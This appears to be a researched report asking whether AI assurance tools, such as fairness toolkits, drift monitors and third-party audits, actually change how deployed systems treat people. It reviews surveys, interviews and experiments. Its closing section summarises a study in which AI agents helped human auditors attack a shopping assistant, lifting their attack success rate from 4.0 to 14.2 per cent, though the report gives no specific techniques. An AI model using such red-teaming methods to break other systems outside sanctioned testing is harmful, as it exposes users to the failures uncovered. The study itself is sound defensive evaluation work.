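# Do bought-in AI assurance tools change how deployed systems behave?

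## What AI assurance tools do, and how a change in behaviour would show

An AI assurance tool is software or a service that measures, monitors or vouches for an AI system's behaviour and comes from outside the team that builds the system. It may be a free code library, a subscription, or an engagement that ends in a report or a certificate. The market is young and growing. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market, which together were worth about £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024. It describes the quality of what they sell as "currently unclear".

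The developer builds the AI system, and the deployer uses it on real people or tasks. They may be the same firm, but often the deployer has bought the system and cannot inspect its inner workings. Deployed behaviour means what the system does to the real people it is used on, as distinct from its test scores or the documents that describe it.

### Three kinds of product

A fairness toolkit is a software library that computes differences in a model's results between groups and offers methods to reduce them. Fairlearn is a typical open-source example. The user supplies the model's predictions, the correct answers where they exist, and a group label for each person. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* includes the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's, which hiring auditors call the impact ratio. It also includes equal opportunity, which compares how often qualified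 people in each group are chosen. Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, sorts the methods for reducing differences by whether they change the data before training, the training itself, or the model's outputs afterwards. Mim also checked 62 open-source fairness repositories for recent activity and found that only 20 were actively maintained.

A monitoring product watches a system while it is in use and raises alerts. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* describes the usual mechanism. The software records how each input was distributed in the training data, computes the same distribution for recent live data, and measures the distance between the two. It notifies the customer if the distance passes a threshold the customer has set. This catches drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in how those data relate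 to the right answer. The software can check whether the model is still accurate only if the customer also supplies the true outcomes.

Third-party evaluation is testing or review by an organisation that neither built the system nor runs it, regardless of who pays for it. For example, the British Standards Institution sells a service called Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing, in which it examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets. The service uses an international standard, ISO/IEC 24027, to keep its bias measurements consistent. Third-party evaluators depend on what the client will show them. The UK government reports that assurance firms see lack of access to information about AI systems as a barrier, and that clients withhold it for reasons including commercial confidentiality.

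### Who buys, and why

Law is the most obvious reason to buy these tools. New York City requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act will impose duties on "high-risk" systems. The Act is a weaker incentive for now. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates after this year's amendments as 2 December 2027 for one class of high-risk system and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Companies that follow the Act's official technical standards will be presumed to comply with it. The only such standard for high-risk systems published by that October covers quality management, meaning a provider's procedures.

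*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the industry association techUK, reports that investors also want assurance evidence as part of due diligence and that customers' procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts (DSIT is the British technology ministry). Reputation is harder to document as a motive, but the UK government notes that for the public, the identity of the assuring organisation matters as much as the process, which is a reason to pay for a well-known name.

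Insurers could be the most demanding customers, since they lose money when a system misbehaves, but many are now backing away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Among those still offering cover, Beazley first asks structured questions about AI governance, which a company can answer with documents. Munich Re agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the client and pays out if the model falls short, so its contract depends on measured behaviour. Most insurers cannot do the same because, according to CSIS, they cannot see whether "claimed risk controls actually exist".

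### From purchase to changed behaviour

Suppose an employer uses a model to decide which applicants get an interview. Two hundred people apply, half from Group A and half from Group B, and a panel later reads every file and judges who was qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 40 |
| Approved by the model | 50 | 30 |
| Approved and qualified | 40 | 24 |
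| Selection rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Share of qualified applicants approved | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The impact ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The gap for qualified people is 0.8 against 0.6: a qualified applicant from Group A has four chances in five of an interview, and one from Group B has three in five. (A different calculation shows no gap at all. Of the people the model approves, 80 per cent are qualified in each group, 40 out of 50 and 24 out of 30. A vendor who published only that figure would be telling the truth.)

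The impact ratio is much easier to calculate than the gap for qualified people because it needs only decisions and group labels. To calculate the gap, someone has to find out which rejected applicants were qualified, and few employers have a panel that reads every file.

Five steps separate the purchase of a tool from any benefit to Group B. The process can stop at any of them, and what it leaves behind depends on where it stops.

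1. The tool measures. An analyst runs the toolkit and gets 0.6. If matters end there, the result is a number on a laptop.
2. Someone reports it. Now there is a document, an alert or a certificate, and at least one other person could know about the gap.
3. Someone with authority decides what to do, which may mean ordering a repair, withdrawing the model or accepting the gap. A decision to repair that nobody carries out leaves a promise in the minutes.
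4. The system is changed, and the changed version goes into use. Applicants now meet different behaviour, but nobody knows whether it is better.
5. A re-test, a second measurement after the claimed fix, checks whether behaviour changed as intended. If it did not, the firm at least knows that it has to go back to step 3.

Suppose the developer builds a new version that approves eight more qualified people from Group B and treats everyone else as before. In the laboratory, the share of qualified Group B applicants approved rises to 32 / 40 = 0.8, which closes the gap with Group A, and the impact ratio rises to 0.38 / 0.5 = 0.76. Results for real applicants don't change until the new version replaces the old one. If the same 200 people applied on the day of the measurement, the report or the decision, the live model would still produce an impact ratio of 0.6 and approval rates for qualified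 applicants of 0.8 in Group A and 0.6 in Group B.

The re-test also has to measure the right thing. Suppose a different repair approved 20 more unqualified people from Group B and changed nothing for qualified applicants. Selection rates would be equal and the impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0, but a qualified person from Group B would still have a 0.6 chance of an interview. Fairlearn warns against reading too much into the ratio for this sort of reason. It also warns against the "four-fifths rule", under which many people treat any ratio above 0.8 as fair. This repair would pass that rule, while the earlier, more useful one would fail with a ratio of 0.76. The rule comes from American federal employment law, where a lower ratio can be initial evidence of discrimination but does not prove it. Fairlearn considers the rule invalid anywhere else.

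Most tools on sale cover the early part of the chain. The Azure monitor notifies the customer, who can also set up an alert to start a retraining job, but retraining on records with the same skew may well reproduce it. The instructions for a rival product, Arize's *Continuously Monitor*, say, "A monitor is only useful if it reaches the right people," and also explain how to mute one. A drift monitor might never fire in the example above, because it compares live data with a baseline and would detect no change if the model had treated Group B badly in the same way since its first day.

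Step 3 is difficult for a deployer that bought its model. The employer can adjust a cut-off, send borderline cases to a person, or stop using the product, but only the vendor can retrain the model. An audit that the employer commissions may therefore go to someone who wants to fix the model and has the budget to do so, but has no access to the code.

### Telling whether the tool made the difference

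Researchers distinguish a tool's usability from its effectiveness, which sales brochures tend to merge. Usability is how easily the intended people can use the tool; effectiveness is whether using it causes the intended outcome. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) found far more testing of usability than of effectiveness. It also draws a distinction, borrowed from medicine and education, between effectiveness and efficacy, which is whether a tool works under ideal conditions, such as a laboratory session with a tutorial and a tidy dataset. Such a session may be a fair test of whether people can operate the software, but it is much weaker evidence of effectiveness because it leaves out the colleagues, deadlines and managers that would affect any result in practice.

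*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which pilots an assurance framework on two real systems, defines "effectiveness" as the extent to which the framework can diagnose problems, suggest solutions and improve the practices around a system. A framework could do all of this and leave applicants with the same odds as before, so the word can mean less than a buyer might assume. This report applies the stricter test of whether a deployed system's behaviour changes.

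One way to fail that test is what sociologists who study organisations call decoupling, a gap between the procedures an organisation adopts formally and what it does in practice. For example, a company may complete its audits on schedule and hold its committee meetings while the impact ratio stays at 0.6. This need not involve bad faith. Berman and colleagues cite several studies in which a company's structure and incentives got in the way of tools that staff were willing to use. They also cite work by Metcalf and colleagues on algorithmic impact assessments, which firms can use for their own ends. Outsiders may then end up worse informed than if there had been no audit. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, points out that vague standards, or standards written by the company under audit, can lend credibility to an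 inadequate system.

If the numbers don't change after an audit, the result is fairly easy to interpret, but an improvement is harder because it can have causes unrelated to the tool. The employer in the earlier example might buy a toolkit and never act on it. The following year, 50 of the 100 Group B applicants might be qualified, up from 40, perhaps because a local college has opened a new course. The unchanged model would still approve 60 per cent of the qualified people in Group B and 10 per cent of the unqualified, making 30 + 5 = 35 approvals. If Group A's results stayed the same, the impact ratio would rise from 0.6 to 0.7, and a before-and-after chart would make it look as if the toolkit had caused the improvement.

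Chance alone could produce a shift of that size. With 100 people in each group, the conventional 95 per cent range around a ratio of 0.6 is roughly 0.42 to 0.86. Companies also often look for a tool just after an unusually bad result, which would tend to be followed by a more ordinary one even if they did nothing.

The remedy is a comparison group of similar employers or teams that did not get the tool. If their average ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.70 over the same year, about 0.09 of the buyer's 0.10 gain would probably have happened anyway, and the best estimate of the tool's effect is 0.01. This subtraction assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That is doubtful when the buyers are the firms that already cared most about fairness, so researchers prefer to assign the tool at random where they can. Berman and colleagues list practical obstacles to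 random assignment: open-source tools change during a study, development teams keep altering how they work, and people in the comparison group may get the tool themselves. They note that education researchers run trials in schools despite similar difficulties.

### What a document can do by itself

A chain that stops at step 2 still produces records that people outside the company may use. If the employer's files show that it knew about the 0.6 in March and left the model running until December, a court may take that into account. An investigator looking into a failure needs records of who knew what, and Arize logs every change to a monitor, including who made it and when. A buyer who sees audit reports from two vendors can choose the one with the smaller gap, and applicants then face a better model even though neither vendor has changed its code.

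The experience of cyber insurers suggests caution about how often this happens. They spent two decades asking clients about their security. CSIS recounts a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that the insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. The questionnaires did little to discipline clients. The claim that an assurance report is "only paperwork" therefore needs evidence of how its readers responded, such as whether a buyer switched vendors, an insurer changed its terms or a court relied on the report.

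## Surveys and interviews on how companies adopt the tools

Most research on what happens to these tools inside companies relies on asking the people who work there. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 such studies. The review also covers company policies and software built in-house, because "responsible AI" is the industry's umbrella term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related matters.

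The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer-science databases by keyword. They added targeted searches in other fields, then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that contained evidence from people who work on AI in industry. The last requirement excluded papers that evaluated a tool or described a case without interviewing, surveying or observing anybody. A study that only measured a live product's error rates before and after its developer adopted a toolkit would have been excluded, so the review cannot show how common such studies are.

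Interviews were the most common method in the collection, appearing in 106 papers with 27 participants on average. Surveys appeared in 28 papers and workshops in 26, and some papers used more than one method. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them questions as they go, and only two ran controlled experiments. Nine papers had participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, where Fairlearn originated. All nine have written papers that met the criteria, so they know the field well but are partly reviewing their own work.

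### Toolkit use before and after 2023

For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) conducted 35 interviews and surveyed 267 practitioners. They described it as the first systematic study of what commercial product teams needed to build fairer systems. Deng and colleagues cite it and other studies as finding that companies reacted to outside reports of bias and seldom looked for disparities themselves. In another 2019 study, some staff had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities".

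Two years later, Lee and Singh compared six open-source fairness toolkits through interviews and a survey. They found that people who wanted to use the toolkits often did not understand how measures such as the impact ratio and equal opportunity differed. Many participants in studies from this period had never heard of such toolkits until a researcher showed them one.

The answers change from 2023. The reviewers cite five studies in which practitioners used toolkits such as Fairlearn in their ordinary work, often after adapting them. Fairness specialists told Smith and colleagues in 2025 that they had built dedicated pipelines for fairness testing and found ways around internal obstacles. Voria and colleagues found that testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where the employer supported it. Earlier research had found that fairness checklists were rarely used in daily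 work, but by 2024 Madaio and colleagues saw data scientists and product managers rewriting the items and building them into their existing software.

Other companies keep databases of failures that users have reported, and some leading firms require an AI tool to meet a risk threshold before release. Setting a threshold is probably the most promising of these practices, because the company decides in advance what it will do about a bad result. Without one, companies tend not to make that decision.

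The reviewers give no figure for the share of companies that use a toolkit, and they could not have estimated one from a collection of interviews. Part of the rise may also be due to who was recruited for interviews. As companies created jobs for fairness specialists, researchers could interview more of these specialists, who are more likely than ordinary developers to use specialist tools. Vaast avoided this problem by returning in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020. They had noticed a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is evidence that attitudes changed, but it does not show how many of the 26 used a tool.

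Even honest answers don't show whether a tool changed how a deployed system behaves. A developer can truthfully say that the team ran Fairlearn on a hiring model and then retrained it, and still not know what happened to applicants' chances. Finding out takes a re-test on live decisions, which many respondents will never have seen, and a larger sample does not solve this problem. The direction of bias in the answers is also unclear, since an executive has a reason to describe governance as sound and an overworked fairness specialist has a reason to describe it as neglected. Interviews are much more useful for learning why a process stalled, because the people who could not get the data or time they needed usually remember it.

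### Where the work stalls

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other development work, and more than 120 report that the staff who do it lack expertise. These counts do not measure how many companies have either problem. They also combine six years of papers, so they cannot show whether the problems eased as toolkit use rose. Both could persist despite wider use. Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe in 2024 and found broad agreement that their companies had responsible-AI policies. The survey also found that organisations struggled to apply the guidelines that large technology companies publish, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development.

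Product teams, rather than the people who run the tests, often set the deadlines and budgets. Participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 said they only had time for surface-level checks for bias. Leaders frequently pushed back when more work would cost money or delay a launch. Review boards could in principle settle such disputes, but Deng and colleagues found that these boards were rare and often lacked clear authority. The problem is worse at startups, many of which are struggling to survive and have no dedicated team.

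Regulation has not reliably solved this. In studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination law already applies, companies often wrote fairness testing into their formal requirements but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it, which is a fairly clear case of decoupling policy from practice.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is based partly on meetings that researchers observed at a single technology company in 2023. They sat in on three governance team meetings, eight project team meetings, and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist, so their evidence does not depend entirely on what staff chose to tell an interviewer. The researchers set out to improve the company's templates, checklists and audit procedures, but concluded that the bigger problem was practitioners' resistance to engaging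 with them at all. They warn against generalising from one company.

Missing data can stop the process at the first step. An employer that does not record applicants' sex or ethnicity cannot calculate an impact ratio. Deng and colleagues report that restrictions on collecting such data are a common difficulty, notably in finance. A company that wants to audit its AI service for bias may also find that another firm, which built an application on top of the service, holds the sensitive records.

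Responsibility becomes unclear along the same supply chain. The developer of a general-purpose model may not see how people use the finished product, and the firm that builds the product may not know what choices went into the model. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each company can see. Responsibility can also be unclear within one company, for instance when the model changes every few weeks and someone has to keep the documentation up to date.

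More than 100 of the papers report that the available tools and guidelines are too general for the product being assessed. Standard fairness libraries were made for classification, such as accepting or rejecting applicants. A team working on a chatbot worries about invented facts, an inappropriate tone or emotional manipulation, which selection rates don't measure. Researchers have also seen people misapply measures that did suit the product. Most of the 161 studies concern older predictive systems, and the reviewers think it is unclear how well the findings apply to generative AI. They say researchers still need to study companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

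Until about 2022, the usual complaint in these studies was that nobody documented their work. Passi and Jackson, who did fieldwork in industry, found that poor records of how a team had chosen its metrics made the evaluation results ambiguous. Some companies now include documentation in employees' performance targets, which has kept people doing a laborious task they used to skip. Better records should also make re-tests easier, since it is hard to repeat a measurement without knowing how it was first done. But employees can meet the target by writing a report whether or not anyone acts on it, and practitioners in several studies feared that their work was turning into box-ticking.

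In Lauren Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law, employers set up procedures that courts treated as evidence of diligence even when practice had not changed. The reviewers suggest that something similar may already be happening with AI. The interviews make that plausible, but showing it would require comparing the procedures with how the systems behaved.

### How often anyone tests the tools

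A company could avoid some of this trouble by choosing a better tool, if it could find out which ones work. Berman and colleagues examined the public evidence. In late 2022 they listed 243 tools, narrowed them to 145 that fitted their definition, and chose 27 of those to cover a broad range. They then read 37 publications about the 27.

Only four of the publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two studied the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and one over a series of pilot workshops. A third asserted that a workshop guide had a societal impact, and the fourth observed that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed. None of the four tested whether a fairness toolkit had improved a product, although software toolkits were the most common type of tool in the sample (ten of the 27). Four other publications used case studies to support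 claims about effectiveness, but it was not the focus of their evaluations. Berman and colleagues could find no evidence of use for seven of the tools.

The usability tests tended to have one person work alone with the software and a familiar public dataset, such as 1994 US census records. In one test, researchers told participants that they would make the decisions for their team, which removed the obstacle that many interviewees describe. Designers also commonly judged a tool by how well it fitted developers' existing habits, which is an odd criterion because several of the tools were meant to change those habits.

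Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined a larger sample of 226 tools and applied a less demanding standard. They counted a tool as validated if its documentation contained any evidence of usability or effectiveness, including a hypothetical case study or a test of the code. Only 82 tools, or 36.3 per cent, qualified. (The paper reports 151 unvalidated tools, but 226 less 82 is 144, which matches its figure of 63.7 per cent.) Model cards, which are short documents describing a model's intended use and performance, qualified on the basis of two hypothetical examples.

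Other researchers may since have tested some of the remaining 144. Kuehnert and colleagues checked only what a prospective user would find with the tool itself, and they doubt that busy organisations look any further. Even the 82 validated tools are concentrated in the middle stages of the work, from collecting data to testing and validating the model. Only 17.1 per cent of them dealt with the initial question of whether an AI system is worth having, and fewer than a quarter dealt with deployment. Developers would find 78 per cent relevant to them, but only 18.3 per cent were relevant to organisational leaders, who are usually the people able to order a repair.

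Both reviews lean towards tools that anyone can obtain. Berman and colleagues dropped two products because they were available only under commercial licences, and Kuehnert and colleagues left out tools that users could get only by special request.

### Paid platforms and their buyers

A paid product might do better or worse than a free library. The vendor's staff can install it, train people and connect it to the company's data, which would help with several of the difficulties above. A manager who has to justify an annual fee also has a reason to make sure somebody uses it. But the customer often cannot inspect the code, outside researchers may need the vendor's permission to test the product, and the vendor wants the customer to renew. Studies of Fairlearn and similar libraries cannot show whether these advantages or drawbacks matter more.

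Many such products are on sale. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) sorts the main providers into categories in its *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026), and the UK government counted 84 specialist firms among British assurance suppliers. There is much less evidence about results, and the most relevant figures come from Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice on technology. In May and June 2025 it surveyed 360 people at organisations outside the software industry with at least 250 employees. According to Gartner's *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025), organisations that had invested in third-party AI governance products were 1.9 times more likely to report higher business value from generative AI. IT-Online reports that, in the same survey, organisations with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times more likely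 to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance.

Both figures are correlations, and neither outcome measures how an AI system treats anyone. The platforms may not be responsible for the benefits, since companies that are further along with AI may be more likely to have both. There is a hint of this in the survey, where organisations that had extended generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users were 3.3 times more likely to report higher value.

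Sellers' surveys mostly measure gaps in companies' AI governance. Trustmarque's *AI Governance Index 2025 report* (2025), which the technology reseller produced with IBM and another firm, says that 93 per cent of organisations use AI and only 8 per cent have governance "fully embedded". Transcend, which sells data-compliance software, reports that 35 per cent of respondents have a framework for AI training data and 15 per cent have fully implemented and consistently enforce one. The same survey asked how respondents would feel about a data-compliance platform.

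The IAPP's figures come from a joint project with Credo AI, a platform vendor. In IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), 77 per cent of organisations say they are working on AI governance. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that 49 per cent of participants in the same survey noted a lack of understanding of governance obligations within their organisation. The full report's executive summary opens with the statement that AI governance "has proved its value to organizations".

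These numbers may well be right, and the gap between having a policy and enforcing it fits what interviewees tell independent researchers. But firms that profit from the gap helped choose the questions, and even a gap as large as they say would not show that buying a platform closes it. Researchers without a product to sell have asked more basic questions. DG Cities' *AI assurance taxonomies*, published by the British government, uses a survey of 1,347 business leaders and managers and 30 interviews to assess how well people understood the vocabulary of AI assurance.

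On motives, Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) gives the familiar list of law, reputation, customers and investors, but expects legal compliance to matter less while governments move towards deregulation. The institute interviewed people who practise or study assurance, so this is not testimony from buyers. It also found that companies have little evidence for judging the quality of an assurance provider. (The institute calls an assessor with a contract with the client a "second party" and keeps "third party" for reviewers who have none. On that definition, much of what firms sell as third-party evaluation is second-party.)

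Employees describe similar motives. Deng and colleagues found that staff often cite regulation to win support for this work, and that a law can help them do so before it takes effect. In two studies, work on explaining a model's outputs also gained support once customers asked for it. Two other studies describe organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, for which a document can be enough, and did little about the underlying harm.

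Public agencies often have to judge a product by what its vendor writes about it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) is based on 20 hours of interviews with vendors and government staff connected with the GovAI Coalition, and on a review of completed "AI FactSheets", the forms on which vendors describe their own systems. Participants described barriers to using the forms effectively.

In *How assurance helps to support AI adoption*, from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, Rachel Kirkham of MindBridge says that some clients in audit lacked the experience to understand what the company's AI tools were doing. MindBridge therefore commissions an annual audit of its algorithms from Holistic AI, a specialist governance platform, which assesses them for privacy, explainability, robustness, resilience and bias. Kirkham says that MindBridge now goes through the same process when it builds new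 models, and asks how customers will use each one and whether it needs further assurance. So the purchase appears to have changed how the company develops software. Finding out whether clients now get better models would require comparing test results from before and after.

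## Experiments that give developers a tool or guidance

Controlled experiments avoid the main weakness of interviews, but researchers have run few of them. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to measuring how finished systems behave, though it did not test a fairness toolkit. The researchers gave engineers better data, a reminder or written advice, and then scored their algorithms against the right answers.

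### Better data, a reminder or written advice

About 400 machine-learning engineers took part. Most were on a university bootcamp and did the experiment as graded homework. The bootcamp group had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31 per cent of them had been software engineers at a household-name company. The researchers also used an online platform to hire 60 freelancers, who had 3.9 years of experience on average.

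Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability from the sort of biographical details found on a job application. The data came from an international OECD survey of adults that includes a standardised test, so the researchers knew how each person had scored. Each engineer then applied their algorithm to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

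The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed against women | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Skewed against women | A non-technical note that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and advice | Skewed against women | The same note, and a short jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative data |

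In the registered plan for *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the skewed file a "dataset of convenience" and say that the people in it fit stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. An algorithm trained on a file in which most women have low scores will learn to predict low scores for women, even if women in the wider population do better.

The researchers also varied the rewards at random within each group. Some students had to reach a higher accuracy than others to pass, and some could earn more extra credit for the same improvement. The researchers checked for direct discrimination by comparing the predictions for pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. They graded everyone on a representative sample, so an engineer who corrected the skew could expect a better mark.

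The training data mattered most. Engineers with representative data produced less biased predictions, and one-third of the benefit came from their working longer and responding more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues attribute this to an extra hour of work achieving more when the data are good. The finding weakens the case for most assurance tools, which measure or adjust a model but do not supply the missing records.

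The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. Suppose a woman's true score is 250 and two engineers' algorithms predict 210 and 270. The average prediction is 240, and the 10-point shortfall is the bias. Each prediction is also 30 points from that average, and variance measures this scatter. If a reminder made both engineers more careful, their algorithms might predict 230 and 250. The mean squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, would fall from 1,000 to 200, but the algorithms would still underrate her by 10 points on average. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think the reminder had solved the problem.

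Programmers who understood the written advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of programmers who received only the reminder. The researchers assigned the advice at random, but not the understanding of it, so the people who understood it may have been stronger programmers who would have done better anyway. The result therefore doesn't show that better teaching would bring everyone up to their level. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in their plan that programmers might misunderstand the techniques, ignore them or implement them incorrectly.

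The four-page summary of the experiment gives one number for these effects, the one-third, and describes the rest in words. It therefore ranks the interventions without showing how much their effects differed.

The experiment also tested a popular alternative to tools, hiring different people. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased algorithms. However, two men's prediction errors were more likely to be correlated, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

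### First encounters with a toolkit

Researchers have studied fairness toolkits mostly by watching a small number of people work on made-up tasks. In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) had 20 practitioners use toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario. The toolkits strongly influenced those decisions, although they presented their results poorly. The participants reviewed output that the researchers had selected, rather than running the software themselves. The toolkits' influence may not have improved the decisions, since a misleading chart could be as persuasive as a sound one.

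In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) had practitioners write the code themselves. The participants had met fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit, and 11 completed the study. Before the interview, each spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to predict which students needed extra tutoring, using records of about 650 students in Portuguese secondary schools. During the interview, they explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source equivalent, for half an hour. They then chose one and tried to assess and repair their model with it, thinking aloud as they worked.

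Seven participants had set out to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to yes-or-no predictions because both toolkits offered more support for those. The switch could affect who gets help. A school with 20 tutoring places could use predicted grades to find the 20 pupils who are furthest behind, whereas a yes-or-no model might flag 60 pupils and give the school no way to choose among them. The toolkit could then report equal treatment for a model that no longer did what the school needed. Only two participants objected to letting the software determine the problem.

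Another mistake was trying to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes. Nine of the 11 identified sex as a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine made this mistake. Researchers call the approach "fairness through unawareness", and it often fails because other records may reveal the same information. In the earlier hiring example, deleting the column for Group B membership would achieve little if most people in Group B had attended the same two schools and the model's data still included the school. None of the seven considered whether a seemingly neutral attribute might reveal a sensitive one in this way.

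Most participants copied their code from tutorials, and only one tried to reason through what a choice of fairness measure would imply. Deng and colleagues accept that the time limit may have encouraged this, but participants said they would do the same at work. In a survey by the same researchers, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

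Unlike these two studies, *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) observed people doing comparable tasks with and without a toolkit. It involved 30 practitioners. Ten, who had no practical experience of algorithmic fairness, first talked through how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers then taught them to use either Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 and set a second task, predicting who would make heavy use of medical services. The other 20 already knew one of the toolkits and did only the first task, with that toolkit available.

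The ten newcomers did not naturally think about fairness in the first task, but after the tutorial they discussed whether the model's results might be unfair, compared measures and considered repairs. This is probably the best evidence that a toolkit can prompt someone who has a model to take the first step of measuring its fairness.

But this evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the newcomers also spent the first part of the session answering an interviewer's questions about what they had missed. Some credited those questions more than the software. No group did both tasks with the questions but without the tutorial, so how much each contributed is unknown.

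The toolkits had no visible effect, good or bad, on whether people thought about wider harms, such as using data that invade patients' privacy or building a model that nobody should build. Many participants also trusted the software too much. Six of the ten newcomers ran every available measure without considering what it meant, and were satisfied if a few arbitrarily chosen ones came out well. Four of the nine people with somewhat more experience did the same, as did two of the 11 with the most.

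That pattern suggests people become more critical with practice, although the groups are very small and uncritical users may lose interest sooner. The type of experience also seemed to matter. Participants who had discussed the subject with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to suit the case, while half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every measure without asking what it meant. If this holds more widely, a company that buys a toolkit may get more from it by also paying for a few days with someone who knows its limits.

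### Too much trust in explanations

Overconfidence occurs with interpretability tools as well as fairness software. These tools chart how each input affects a model's predictions, and companies use them to look for faults before a model goes live. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could find such faults. They trained models on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and asked the data scientists about six common problems, most of which they had planted in the data.

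One problem imitated a careless way of filling in missing values. For 10 per cent of the high earners, the researchers replaced the person's age with 38, the average for the whole dataset. The model learned that being exactly 38 was a sign of a high income, and the chart showed a spike at that age. Only four of 11 data scientists at a large technology company noticed that something was wrong. One participant admitted not knowing why the spike was there but decided it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it.

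On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a randomised survey of 197 data scientists. Some saw the real charts, and others saw charts relabelled so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Those who saw the relabelled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the content entirely. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across the whole survey, only 18.3 per cent rated the model's readiness as low, and 14.2 per cent were neutral.

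The scrambling changed only the explanation. The model was still right about 90 per cent of the time on test data, so someone relying on that figure could reasonably have approved it despite an odd chart. But several respondents cited the charts as their reason for approving it, and one who had seen a scrambled version explained why its nonsensical ranking was what anyone would expect. This is worrying for buyers who hope an interpretability tool will stop a bad model.

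People who used InterpretML answered factual questions about the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people who used SHAP. InterpretML displays a type of model simple enough to read directly, while SHAP explains the predictions of a more complex model afterwards. The survey had no group without a tool, so it cannot show whether either product was better than having no tool. Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several later studies in which practitioners and ordinary users also misused interpretability tools or trusted them too much.

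### Tools for testing language-model products

These experiments all used models that predict a number or a category. A shopping assistant that talks with customers can fail in far more ways, and testers cannot try every possible conversation. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents could help people find more of such an assistant's failures. Each of 71 auditors tested a shopping assistant with and without the agents' help. One agent suggested what to try, a second flagged responses that might be failures, and a third drafted the report. The auditor made the final decision on what counted as a failure and what to submit.

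With help, the auditors' average attack success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. An attack is an attempt to make the assistant produce a harmful or faulty response, so the same number of attempts would expose about three and a half times as many failures. This is a large gain for the first step of the chain, and much clearer evidence of better measurement than the fairness-toolkit studies provide. Individual auditors also tried a wider range of attacks, although the suggestions could narrow what they tried next.

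The help was less beneficial at the later stages, where auditors frequently accepted the second agent's assessments and the third agent's drafts with little change. If those agents share a blind spot with the assistant, an auditor's sign-off will not correct it. Balayn and colleagues saw the same habit of accepting a tool's output in newcomers to fairness toolkits, but it may be more serious here because the software is judging what is harmful rather than calculating a ratio.

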